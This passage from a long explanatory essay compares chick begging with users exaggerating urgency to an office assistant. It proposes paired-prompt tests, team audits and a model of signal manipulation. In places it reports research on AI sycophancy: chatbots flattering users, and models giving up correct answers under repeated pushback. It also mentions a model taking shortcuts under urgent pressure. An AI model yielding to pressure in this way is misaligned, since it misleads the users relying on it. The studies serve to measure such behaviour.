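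The laboratory half of the study helps explain how a signal can rise with hunger and still score so low. The researchers took two chicks from each of 25 nests and played them a recording of a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The share of displays that included a full stretch rose from 19 percent at 30 minutes to 36 percent at 60 and 48 percent at 90. If a parent thinks the three times equally likely, seeing a full stretch raises the probability that the chick has gone 90 minutes without food from 33 percent to 48/(19 + 36 + 48), or 47 percent. The chance that it ate 30 minutes ago is still 18 percent. If the parent notices only whether the chick stretched fully, the signal's score is about 3 percent.

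Halfway postures were especially uninformative. A chick usually reached its highest posture at the start and then sank back through the lower ones, so a half-stretched chick might be a very hungry one that was already settling down. When the researchers looked only at the highest posture in each display, level 2 was more common after 30 minutes and level 4 after 90, but level 3 was about equally common after both. In the wild broods, the feeding times for any two postures overlapped by 76 percent on average. The biologists Savagian and Riehl had earlier found something similar in the greater ani, a tropical cuckoo whose chicks mainly showed hunger by begging at full intensity or not at all.

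This pattern looks much more like a pooling equilibrium, in which several levels of need share one signal, than like the separating equilibrium of Godfray's model. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido also suggest that the opening of the display may serve mainly to catch a parent's attention. Starling parents delivered food an average of 3.8 seconds after entering the nest box, while displays in the laboratory lasted about 13 seconds. The researchers trained a classifier to infer hunger from the displays, adding one feature at a time. Accuracy rose sharply with the first two features, how soon the chick began to call and how far it stretched. It then improved little until they added the total length of the display, which parents usually can't use because they have fed a chick before the display ends.

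Parents may not need a more precise signal, because on 93.5 percent of visits they fed only one chick and so only had to pick a hungry one. They favoured the chick that begged first and, among chicks that begged later, those that stretched further. They also favoured heavier chicks and chicks sitting where parents usually deliver food.

Begging could reveal more about need than the low scores suggest, because time since feeding is only part of need. Among equally hungry chicks, smaller ones stretched further, and a small chick may well gain more from a meal. The field study's score may also be low partly because it sorted feeding times into about a hundred classes, which is more precision than a parent needs. But the laboratory example has only three classes and gives a similar result.

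### Is begging costly?

Godfray's model led biologists to expect that begging harms the chick in some way, and many have tested this. They usually take chicks of similar weight, make some beg much longer than others and feed them all the same amount. Early work found that begging uses little energy. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* (Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier experiments had found slower growth in three species and no clear effect in three others, but that every test of the immune system had found a weaker response.

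A chick that begs more normally gets more food, which could make up for the harm. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012), in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, tested this with three chicks from each of eight southern shrike nests. One chick in each trio was fed as soon as it opened its beak. The other two had to beg for about half a minute at every hourly meal, and one of them got about 30 percent more food than the other. They had also injected a harmless plant protein under each chick's skin, which causes more swelling when the immune response is stronger.

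After 24 hours, the skin had swollen by 1.13 mm in the chicks that hardly begged, 0.73 mm in those that begged for the same amount of food, and 0.77 mm in those that begged for extra food. The last figure is 31.9 percent lower than the first. The extra food helped chicks grow but did not measurably improve their immune response. The chicks that begged without extra food grew about as well as the quiet ones, although the same researchers had found slower growth in an earlier experiment. They fed the chicks puppy food in that experiment and boiled egg in this one, so begging may slow growth only when the diet is poor.

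Chicks in both begging groups begged for about 30 seconds an hour, well below the 100 seconds usual in wild shrike nests. The experiment therefore suggests that ordinary begging does chicks some harm, but it didn't test heavier begging. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo also chose the amount of extra food arbitrarily, and nobody knows whether shrike parents would give a chick that much more for begging harder.

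Soler and colleagues suspected that short experiments were missing slower effects, so they ran theirs for five days, with 81 house sparrow nestlings from 21 nests. Some chicks begged for 360 seconds an hour and the others for less than 10, and all received the same number of fly larvae. The chicks that begged more had a weaker immune response after only six hours, and the difference was larger when the researchers repeated the test on the fourth day. Body condition (weight for a given wing length) was the same in both groups for the first day and a half, but from 48 hours on it was worse in the chicks that begged more. A one-day experiment would have missed this difference, and two earlier short experiments on house sparrows had found no loss of growth. The chicks that begged more also used up more of their food in metabolism over the five days, though the difference wasn't statistically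 significant in any single session.

The most careful test so far found no clear harm from extra begging. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, point out that most earlier researchers had roused the begging chicks more often than the chicks they were compared with, six times an hour instead of twice in the sparrow experiment. The stress of being disturbed can itself weaken the immune system, so it might explain the earlier results. The team therefore carried pairs of starling siblings to each session together and played both the same recorded call. One chick was fed as soon as it gaped, while the other had to beg for up to two minutes longer per session. After two days, the siblings showed no clear difference in 14 markers of health, including weight, a stress hormone and several aspects of immunity.

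| Experiment | Chicks | Length | Begging per hour in low and high groups | Effects of more begging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Rueda and Redondo | 24 southern shrikes | 1 day | 2 s and about 30 s | weaker immune response |
| Soler and colleagues | 81 house sparrows | 5 days | under 10 s and 360 s | weaker immune response, worse body condition, higher metabolic use |
| Parejo-Pulido and colleagues | 58 spotless starlings | 2 days | 27 s and 97 s | none clear in 14 markers |

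Disturbance or differences between species could explain why the experiments disagree. The amount of begging doesn't explain it, because the shrikes begged least and still had a weaker immune response. The starling experiment ended at about the point where the sparrows' condition began to decline, so it can't rule out harm that builds up slowly. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido say there is scant support for the idea that begging substantially harms birds. That is fair for short periods, but only one of these experiments lasted long enough to show much about a chick's whole time in the nest.

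Even a perfect measurement of the harm from begging wouldn't settle whether that harm keeps chicks honest, because honesty depends on what a chick would lose and gain by exaggerating. Suppose a chick loses 5 units of health by begging honestly, and one more minute of begging would take 1 more unit but bring food worth 2. A biologist who measures the harm from honest begging would find a large loss, but the chick would still gain 1 unit overall by exaggerating.

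The direct test would be to make a well-fed chick beg as if it were starving and compare the harm with the value of the food. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues explain that this is hard because full chicks don't beg voluntarily. Drugs might make them beg, but one type that could work also interferes with the immune system. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo discuss a study in which biologists gave magpie chicks an appetite stimulant. The treated chicks got more food and had a stronger immune response, but they didn't beg for longer or in more intense postures, so the study provides little evidence about how much exaggerating harms a chick.

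Some harms of begging may also affect only chicks that have just eaten. Vigorous begging might disturb their sleep or digestion, for example, and experiments on hungry chicks wouldn't detect that. Begging can also harm the whole nest, because one chick's loud calls can attract a predator, which typically takes every chick, including the quiet ones.

### Does shared interest keep signals honest?

If conflict makes exaggeration worthwhile, begging should be less honest in species where family members have more reason to compete. Caro, West and Griffin tested this in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* by comparing about 60 species. They found that chicks were less honest when they had siblings in the nest, when their parents were likely to breed again, and when death or divorce made it likely that future siblings would be only half siblings. The comparison drew on 108 earlier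 studies, according to Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016). Long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses, were among the most honest species, while blackbirds and great tits, which have larger broods and often change partners, were among the least honest.

Honesty here means how strongly begging correlates with some measure of need, such as hunger. A correlation doesn't reveal exaggeration that all chicks share. If every great tit chick begged twice as hard as its hunger warranted, the correlation would be the same as if none exaggerated. The comparison therefore shows where begging is a poorer guide to need, which is what matters to a parent choosing between chicks.

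Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accepted the finding about siblings in the nest but disputed the one about relatedness, because of the way Caro and colleagues treated divorce. A chick's relatedness to a full sibling is 0.5 and to a half sibling 0.25. If its parents stay together and raise one more chick, that chick is worth 0.5 to it in evolutionary terms. If one parent dies and the other raises a chick with a new mate, the new chick is worth 0.25. But if the parents divorce, each can raise a chick with a new mate, and the two half siblings are together worth 0.5. Divorce therefore gives a chick no reason to be less honest, yet in the 44 species with the relevant data, it accounted for about half of the measure that Caro and colleagues used.

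Bebbington and Kingma repeated the analysis on the same species (63 by their count), using only the chance that both parents survive to the next season. The correlation between begging and need was practically the same in species where both parents usually survive as in the others (estimated difference −0.026, standard error 0.098). A difference of up to about 0.2 in either direction is compatible with this result, so the data show no effect of kinship but can't rule out a moderate one.

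They also offered another explanation for the original pattern. Species whose parents are likely to breed together again tend to have smaller broods, so their chicks have fewer rivals in the nest. If so, competition for food may explain both findings.

Two studies of chicks fed by unrelated adults suggest that begging can track hunger without kinship. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so a cowbird chick isn't related to the adults that feed it and has no evolutionary reason to spare them or their young. Yet when Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) tested two species of cowbird, the chicks adjusted how hard they begged to their short-term need. Greater anis share nests, so both parents and unrelated adults feed the chicks. *Begging is an honest signal of hunger* reports that the begging of ani chicks reliably reflected their hunger. Neither result rules out exaggeration, because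 a chick could beg harder when it is hungrier and still always beg harder than it needs to.

Rivals may also affect one another's begging directly. In the blue tit study, siblings of the hungry chicks begged for 3.46 seconds on average, up from 2.37 in the control period, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They may have been responding to their hungry nestmates, or getting less food because the parents favoured those nestmates.

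How useful begging is also depends on whether parents can raise the whole brood. Chicks in poor long-term condition tend to beg more in species that usually raise every chick, but condition and begging show no general link in species that often lose some of the brood. Where food is short, parents pay less attention to begging and are more inclined to feed chicks that are larger or have more colourful mouths. In 17 of the 61 species for which biologists have data, parents don't favour the chicks that beg most. This makes sense if parents that can't feed every chick would waste food on one that will die anyway.

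### Do senders learn to exaggerate?

Chicks can also learn how to beg from what gets them fed, although most signalling models treat begging as a fixed rule shaped by evolution. Kedar, Rodríguez–Gironés and colleagues (2001), in *Experimental evidence for offspring learning in parent-offspring communication*, raised house sparrow nestlings by hand and found that equally needy chicks learned within a few hours to beg at very different levels. In natural nests, the postures of hungry chicks correlated with the postures that had previously got them fed.

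The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a chick that is always hungry will beg hard now and will have begged hard at earlier meals even if it has learned nothing. The experiment with hand-raised chicks is more convincing because their needs were equal. If two chicks need food equally and one begs much harder, at least one of them is sending a misleading signal. A chick can do this without intending to mislead. If the adults who feed it respond only to a full stretch, it may come to stretch fully after ten minutes without food as readily as after ninety.

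The finding means that a parent can't always tell which of two chicks is hungrier from how hard they beg. Kedar and colleagues suggest that parents may somehow have to filter out the differences that chicks have learned. Parents could do that by comparing each chick's begging with its usual level. But the experiment doesn't show that learning usually makes begging misleading, because hand-rearing exposes chicks to patterns of reward that they might never meet in a nest. Ordinary parents may reward begging in a way that teaches most chicks to match it to their hunger.

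Later work on the same species is consistent with an important role for experience. *Heritability of Nestling Begging Intensity in the House Sparrow (Passer domesticus)* (Dor and Lotem, 2009) found that genes had a low to moderate influence on how hard chicks begged, after allowing for hunger and weight. The chicks' shared environment mattered much more than their genetic origin. A shared nest can affect chicks in many ways, so this doesn't show that learning caused the differences in begging, but it suggests that inherited rules play a small part.

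### Does begging fall when the response disappears?

If begging persists because it brings food, it should decline once it stops bringing food. *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction* (Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in burying beetles, which raise their young on the body of a small animal such as a mouse. The larvae can eat the carcass themselves, but they also beg by rearing up and touching their parents with their legs until the parents feed them mouth to mouth.

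The researchers kept two populations in which parents could care for their larvae and two in which they couldn't. For 47 generations, they removed the adults in the populations without care after the adults had prepared the carcass and laid their eggs but before the larvae hatched. In the next generation, they placed newly hatched larvae in groups of 15, each with a live foster mother from a population with or without care. After 24 hours, they killed the foster mother, mounted her body in the pose of a parent giving food, and recorded the larvae's behavior once a minute for ten minutes.

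Larvae from the populations without care begged significantly less, whichever kind of foster mother they had. After 42 generations, the researchers allowed beetles from these populations to care for their young again. Males left the nest sooner than males from the other populations, while females stayed about as long as their counterparts.

This change evolved rather than being learned. The larvae in the test had never experienced a parent that ignored them, and all had spent a day with a live foster mother. Their ancestors had lived without parents for 47 generations, during which natural selection favoured larvae that could manage alone. Earlier work on the same populations had found that the larvae evolved relatively larger jaws and became more cooperative. Begging declined as the larvae got better at getting food another way. Bladon and colleagues had only two populations of each kind,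 so chance differences between populations could account for some of the effect.

### What could carry over to people using software

The starling researchers' measure of information works for any signal, including marking a request as urgent. Suppose one office request in ten has a real deadline, and people mark 80 percent of those requests as urgent and 40 percent of the rest. Requests with a deadline are then twice as likely to be marked, so a designer who checks only for a correlation will find one. But 82 percent of the marked requests have no deadline, and the mark removes only about 9 percent of the assistant's uncertainty about whether there is one. That may be enough to choose which request to handle next, much as a parent bird chooses which chick to feed, but it's a poor basis for deciding how many hours of computing a request deserves.

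The starling study also found that individual chicks differed in how strongly their begging changed with hunger. When the researchers left this variation out of their statistics, six or seven features of the calls seemed to depend on hunger, rather than three. People probably differ at least as much. One colleague writes "urgent" about everything, while another mentions a deadline only when it has almost passed. A designer who ignores such differences could easily mistake an uninformative signal for an informative one.

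The finding about learning from reward is the most likely to apply to users, because such learning doesn't require kinship, evolution or an intention to deceive. People may learn faster than sparrows because they can tell each other what works. They may also avoid exaggerating for reasons sparrows don't have, such as embarrassment or concern for a colleague. The sparrow experiment therefore can't show how many users will exaggerate or by how much.

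The effect of competition could plausibly carry over too, since office users compete for the assistant's time as chicks compete for food. The findings on kinship have no obvious use here. The cowbird chick is the closest match to a user who shares an assistant with strangers, and its begging does track its hunger. That may be because a chick can eat only so much. Users have no similar limit, since they nearly always benefit from a faster answer.

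The beetle experiment doesn't show how soon users would stop marking requests as urgent if the assistant began to ignore the marks. They might stop within a week, or they might first try stronger language. Ticking a box also has no effect comparable to the harm that begging may do to a chick's immune system. Biologists find it hard to test false begging in chicks because a full chick won't beg. Researchers can easily run that experiment on people by asking those with no deadline to mark a request as urgent, then measuring what they gain and lose from the false mark.

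## Testing whether users exaggerate and whether the assistant rewards it

A designer has to measure both how far people change their signals when signals matter and how much more help an overstated need brings, because either can happen without the other. Office workers may write "my job depends on this" above every request even though the assistant ignores the sentence. An assistant may also work much harder for anyone who sounds desperate long before any user notices.

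### How far people change their signals

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people change their behavior to influence an algorithm's later recommendations. In their model, a naive listener does whatever is most enjoyable with the current song, while a strategic listener tries to get the most enjoyment from all the songs to come. Only the strategic listener should care how the algorithm learns, or whether it will recommend anything at all.

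The researchers recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme scores. They told half the participants that the algorithm would use their behavior to recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, one group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, another read that it would pay more attention to listening time, and a third read nothing new. The player in fact chose every song at random, so the songs couldn't explain differences between the groups.

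People who had read about likes gave a like or dislike to 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract says 1.9. The group that read nothing new fell in between. Expecting recommendations also added 3.6 likes and dislikes per person, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on other controls such as pause. The effect on likes was larger for people who used music services more than once a week, who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

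Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't fully explain the results. First, each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which didn't say which actions counted, yet the description affected all five kinds of behavior they measured. Second, participants changed behavior that their instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, those who read about listening time pressed "like" less often. Third, people under 35 responded to the prospect of recommendations mainly by skipping faster, while older people mainly used more likes and other controls. The third reason is the weakest, because the two age groups may have had different ideas about how to be helpful.

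If people press "like" strategically, to get better recommendations, then learning that likes count should affect those who expect recommendations more than those who don't, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Some of the difference between 11.7 and 6.4 may therefore come from people cooperating with an instruction. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence that people act strategically.

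In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent of participants described doing something similar on their own platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question suggested examples of the behavior. Some answers do describe false signals, however. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands.

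The experiment shows that people adapt their signals to how they think an algorithm uses them, but not that they overstate need. Someone who presses "like" more often may be giving the algorithm more accurate information, and better recommendations for one listener take nothing away from others.

Research on chatbot users has also found strategic wording, though for other purposes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions in which people described testing chatbots for flattery, then changing their wording or giving the chatbot a persona to reduce it. Others, often isolated or in distress, sought the affirmation. People who discuss chatbots on Reddit probably experiment with them more than most users do.

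Hospitals provide more direct evidence of overstated need. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* reports that some patients in South Africa had learned to complain of collapse, chest pain or shortness of breath, which moved them from the green category to yellow or orange. Doctors would find that the complaint didn't match the category, but the exaggeration still worked because they usually treated the patient anyway rather than argue. Not every mismatch is a lie, since chest pain with a harmless cause can still be frightening.

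People may be more likely to behave dishonestly towards a machine than towards a human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment that found this even when the machine had human-like features. It also notes that many people don't lie even when they would gain from it, and that in one well-known experiment only about 20 percent lied as much as they could. The designer of an office assistant can't use these figures to estimate how often users will exaggerate, and will have to measure it.

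### Testing the assistant with paired requests

A tester can measure what the assistant rewards without involving any users, by giving it the same task twice, once plainly and once with an added claim, and comparing the results. A few more versions are useful because an added sentence can affect the answer for several reasons. For example, the task might be to summarise a contract and list its payment dates.

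| Version | Added sentence | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | the starting point |
| Filler | "I'm working on the third floor today." | the effect of any extra sentence |
| Urgency | "The client meeting is in an hour." | a claimed deadline |
| Distress | "I'm really anxious about this." | emotion |
| Stakes | "I could lose my job over this." | a claimed consequence |
| Plea | "Please be especially thorough." | a request for effort, with no claim of need |

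The versions must differ only in the claim, which is easy to get wrong. In *Under Pressure*, a 2026 experiment on small models, the urgent message says that a system is down and every minute costs real users, but it also tells the model to ship something that works on the visible inputs. A model that then takes a shortcut may be reacting to the emergency or just following the instruction.

The tester should also score speed, effort and quality separately. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the share of answers from the model Haiku 5.5 that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8 percent at low thinking effort to 91.1 percent at high effort. On 1,200 problems about when to stop, high effort gave no detectable improvement over medium effort. An assistant that thinks harder whenever someone claims to be in a hurry could therefore deliver a later answer that is no better.

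To compare quality, the tester can use the blind judging from Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, described earlier. Three judge models read each pair of texts in both orders and could declare a tie. When the two texts differed only in the outcome that the model had been promised, the panel picked a winner in just 3,865 of 8,400 pairs. At that rate of ties, the tester needs roughly 870 pairs to get the 400 or so decided comparisons that bring the margin of error down to 5 percentage points.

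Judges of this kind also tend to favour longer texts. In the same experiment, the exhortation to do well lengthened reports on technical incidents by about 66 words, and the panel preferred longer reports. A separate model that scored the texts blind also rated the proposed actions as more concrete, so the reports differed in more than length. But a tester who doesn't record length could mistake padding for better work.

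Finally, the tester has to decide whose needs to judge the answers by. A half-page summary may be ideal for a user who really has a meeting in an hour. But to find out whether lying about the meeting helps, the tester should judge the answers given with and without the claim by what a user with no meeting would want. The claim may clearly change the assistant's answer and still give that user no benefit, or even a worse summary.

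### What emotional and high-stakes wording changes

The belief that emotional wording improves answers goes back to early tests of language models. According to *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a technique called EmotionPrompt substantially changed performance across six models and 45 tasks. More recent results are weaker. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing the user's emotion before questions from six standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. This usually changed the accuracy of the three models very little, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. Saying "I am extremely afraid" had only slightly more effect than "I am afraid".

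Those tests have fixed right answers, so extra effort may have had little room to show. *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) used a writing task, where it could show more easily. 131 participants asked ChatGPT-4o to write a public statement about a toy that had made children ill, then asked it twice to improve the statement, in an assigned tone. Four raters who didn't know the tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 for a neutral tone, 3.70 for praise and 3.53 for anger. Blame averaged 3.32, which was not clearly different from neutral.

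Participants wrote these messages themselves, so the angry ones may also have contained more specific criticism. Bernays and colleagues controlled for the messages' length but not their content. In a second task, about an ethical dilemma, the overall differences fell just short of statistical significance, and the paper's abstract and results section disagree about which emotion had which effect. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

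The newer models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, which responded to pleas, wrote no better when the sponsor promised to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. They wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its responses won 61.2 percent of the decided comparisons. All these stakes concerned third parties, so the experiment didn't test a claim such as "I could lose my job over this". For recent models, there is good evidence that asking for effort can improve open-ended writing, but little evidence that a claim of personal need adds anything. None of these experiments included the strongest current models.

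Wording may matter more when the assistant decides who gets help. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five older models and ten doctors whether patients could manage at home, needed to be seen, or needed a test or referral. They rewrote some patient descriptions to sound more emotional or more anxious, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 91.7 percent of the time on the original descriptions. Agreement fell by 10 percentage points when the patient sounded more emotional.

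The rewriting could have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged across all kinds of rewriting, the doctors' accuracy changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that emotional patients got more care, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewriting often made this worse. An office could use the same method by asking a few experienced managers to rank the original and rewritten versions of a request, then checking whether the assistant changes the rank of requests that the managers would leave in place.

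Users can also want agreement instead of effort. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) found that positive emotional wording made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment from October 2026, suggests that emotional wording is not what makes models give in. The experiment put 200 questions to eight models, including Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. In each conversation, the user asked a question and then pushed a particular answer three times. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

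The user repeated the claim alone in one condition and put a lead sentence before the same words in twelve others. Eight of these leads used a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority, and four expressed emotions such as joy or despair. Models ended up adopting the user's answer in 15.0 percent of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9 percent with fallacious leads and 13.2 percent with emotional ones. The rate varied far more with the kind of question, from 1.3 percent for well-established facts to 29.7 percent for hard logic puzzles and 77.0 percent for personal choices.

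These results are for models with reasoning switched off. When Yang and colleagues set reasoning to the maximum for two of the models, neither adopted any wrong answers on the logic and algebra problems. The researchers measured yielding, not effort or quality, and none of their lead sentences claimed a deadline or a need. An office that wants to know whether "the client is waiting" makes its assistant accept a doubtful figure would have to add that lead itself.

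### An audit of the urgent-request assistant

The designer can begin with the paired test. Suppose the office takes 200 past requests and sends each one through the assistant twice, with and without the urgent mark. Marked requests come back nine minutes sooner on average, and judges who don't know which requests were marked see no difference in quality. A user without a deadline would then gain only a faster response from a false mark, and the size of that benefit would depend on how much they value the nine minutes.

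To compare users, the office chooses half of its teams at random and lets the requests they mark urgent jump the queue. For the other teams, the assistant records the mark but ignores it. The office tells everyone truthfully which rule applies to them. It assigns whole teams because colleagues share tips. It also needs a fair number of teams, because with only a few, a single product launch could account for the whole difference between the groups.

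After a month, someone who can't see the marks checks a random sample of requests against calendars and later emails to see which had real deadlines. The sample has to include unmarked requests, or the office won't learn how many people with deadlines never use the mark. The results, scaled to 1,000 requests in each group, might look like this.

| | Mark is ignored | Mark jumps the queue |
|---|---|---|
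| Requests with a deadline that users marked | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Requests without a deadline that users marked | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| All marked requests | 150 | 450 |
| Share of marked requests with a deadline | 40% | 20% |

Giving marked requests faster service has produced 300 extra marks. Thirty of them come from people with real deadlines who didn't bother to mark their requests when marking had no effect. The other 270 are on requests without a deadline, and they are the best estimate of how much exaggeration the reward causes. The 90 false marks in the group whose marks are ignored can't be a response to faster service in this office. They may be mistakes or habits from other software.

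A real rise in need increases both the number of marked requests and the share of them that have a deadline, whereas spreading exaggeration increases the number but lowers the share. If the end of the quarter doubles the number of deadlines and people otherwise behave as before, marked requests rise from 150 to 200 in one group and from 450 to 500 in the other. The share with a deadline rises from 40 to 60 percent in the first group and from 20 to 36 percent in the second.

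The estimate of 270 can be wrong in either direction. Some requests are urgent for reasons that no calendar shows, such as having to leave early to collect a sick child. Random assignment should spread these cases evenly, but people are more likely to mark them where the mark works, so the audit would count some honest marks as exaggeration. If people in the ignored group keep marking everything out of habit, the difference between the groups will be too small. Users who find out about the audit can also add meetings to their calendars.

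Without a comparison group, the office could easily misread a change over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, some using personalised versions. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. A researcher who had followed only the people with personalised models could have attributed all of these changes to personalisation. Office workers may also use the urgent mark more in their second month simply because they have got used to it.

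A new way of making requests can also change what people say. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) describes an English doctors' practice that replaced its walk-in sessions with an online form, which receptionists filled in for some patients. *Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider* notes that people generally report more symptoms and more serious ones by computer than in person or by phone. After such a switch, patients may be less reserved, and some of the words in their requests would be the receptionists'. Anyone comparing requests from before and after might wrongly conclude that patients had become sicker or less honest.

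Where random assignment isn't possible, the office can look for weaker signs in its records.

| Sign | Suggests exaggeration | Suggests real need | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user opens the answer | hours later | immediately | a cancelled meeting leaves an honest request unopened |
| Stated deadlines | many fall just inside the limit for priority | they match the calendar | people round to "an hour" anyway |
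| One person's marks over time | nearly every request, soon after the first fast answer | they follow the workload | a new project can change the workload for months |
| Marks after the reward ends | they fall sharply | they continue | people with real deadlines also abandon a useless mark |

The paired test and the comparison between users may give different results. If people write "I could lose my job" in every request but the paired test shows no effect, they are acting on a false belief, and telling them so may be enough. If the assistant rewards the sentence but few people use it yet, the office should expect more people to start using it, because even hand-raised sparrows learned within hours which kind of begging got them fed.

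The paired test is easy enough to repeat whenever the underlying model changes. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues that a good prompt for GPT-4o is not necessarily a good one for GPT-5. Similarly, an exaggeration that works on one model may not work on another. The comparison between teams has to run longer because users need time to discover which exaggerations work and to tell one another.

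## Deciding how strongly the assistant should respond

Once an audit has shown that people exaggerate to get more help, the designer has to decide how strongly the assistant should still respond to their signals. If it ignores them, people with real deadlines wait with everyone else, but if it takes them at face value, too much of the help goes to whoever exaggerates most. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the economists Frankel and Kartik (2021) found that a designer should still respond to a signal, but less strongly than the latest data seem to justify.

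### How exaggeration grows with the reward

Suppose the office replaces its urgent mark with an urgency score, which a small model works out from the wording of each request. Let η be how far a user's true need lies above or below the average, and let x be the score. The assistant then gives help of

y = βx + β₀,

where β is the response strength and β₀ is a constant that the designer adds to everyone's help or takes away from it. Help and need are on the same scale, so the ideal is y = η.

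While the score has no effect, users describe their requests plainly and x equals η. Once it brings more help, they push it up:

x = η + mβγ.

The user's readiness to game, γ, covers skill at exaggerating, willingness to do it and desire for the extra help. The signal's manipulability, m, is the same for everyone. If m is 1 and β is 0.5, a user with a readiness of 2 adds 1 unit to their score, and one with a readiness of 0 adds nothing.

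This formula follows if exaggerating gets harder the further a user takes it. Suppose that inflating the score by b gets the user βb in extra help but causes b²/(2mγ) in effort or unease. The user does best to stop at b = mβγ, because beyond that point the added effort or unease outweighs the added help. Halving the response strength β therefore halves the exaggeration.

Frankel and Kartik measure the designer's loss as the average of (y − η)², the squared gap between help and need. Substituting the two equations gives

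y − η = mβ²γ − (1 − β)η + β₀.

The best constant cancels the average of the other terms. If need and readiness to game are uncorrelated, what remains is

loss = (1 − β)²σ_η² + m²β⁴σ_γ²,

where σ_η² and σ_γ² are the variances of need and of readiness to game. A weak response makes the first term large, because the assistant neglects real differences in need. A strong one makes the second term large, because the assistant rewards differences in exaggeration. The second term rises steeply because a higher β makes people exaggerate more and also turns more of each exaggeration into help.

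### Three ways to set the strength

When both variances and m equal 1, the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. Readers can use this formula to check each of the following rules with a calculator.

A developer who follows the naive rule fits the assistant to data from before the score mattered. In those data the score equals the need, so the developer sets β to 1. Users then start to exaggerate, and the loss is 0 + 1 = 1.00. Ignoring the score also gives a loss of 1 + 0 = 1.00, so the naive rule is no better than having no signal.

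A more careful developer notices the change, collects new scores, checks the true need behind a sample of them and fits the relationship again. If users were reacting to a strength of β, the new best-fitting slope is

covariance of x and η ÷ variance of x = 1/(1 + β²).

The first refit after the naive rule gives a strength of 0.5. Users then exaggerate less, so the next refit gives 0.8, and the three after that give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65. The swings get smaller until the strength settles at 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β = 1. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, because the rule is the best response to the behavior it produces. The rule's loss there is 0.32.

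The third developer takes users' reactions into account from the start and picks the β that minimises the loss formula itself. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2β³ + β = 1, so β is 0.59 and the loss is 0.29. This is a committed rule: the developer has to announce it and keep to it, even though a refit on data from users who have adapted to 0.59 would give 1/(1 + 0.59²), or 0.74.

The loss has two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if the developer used the scores as well as possible. Misallocation is the additional error from using them less well.

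| Rule | Strength | Information loss | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

There is no misallocation at the fixed point, so lowering the strength slightly adds very little. Lowering it from 0.68 to 0.63, for example, adds about 0.01 of misallocation but removes about 0.03 of information loss, because people's scores are more informative when they exaggerate less. Each further cut adds more misallocation and removes less information loss, until the two changes are equal at 0.59.

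Most of the improvement in this example comes from abandoning the naive rule. Refitting cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.32, and committing cuts it by only another 0.03. Frankel and Kartik show that, without correlation, the ratio of the committed strength to the fixed point falls from 1 towards 0.79 as exaggeration becomes a bigger problem. A designer who knows only the fixed point could therefore probably reduce the loss by setting the strength about a tenth below it.

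### Even and uneven exaggeration

If everyone had a readiness to game of exactly 1, exaggeration would not reduce accuracy. At full strength, each user would add 1 to their score, the designer would set the constant to −1 to correct for it, and everyone would get exactly the help they need. Without that correction, accuracy suffers. In the worked example, if readiness averages 1 and the naive developer leaves the constant at zero, the loss is 2.00 instead of 1.00.

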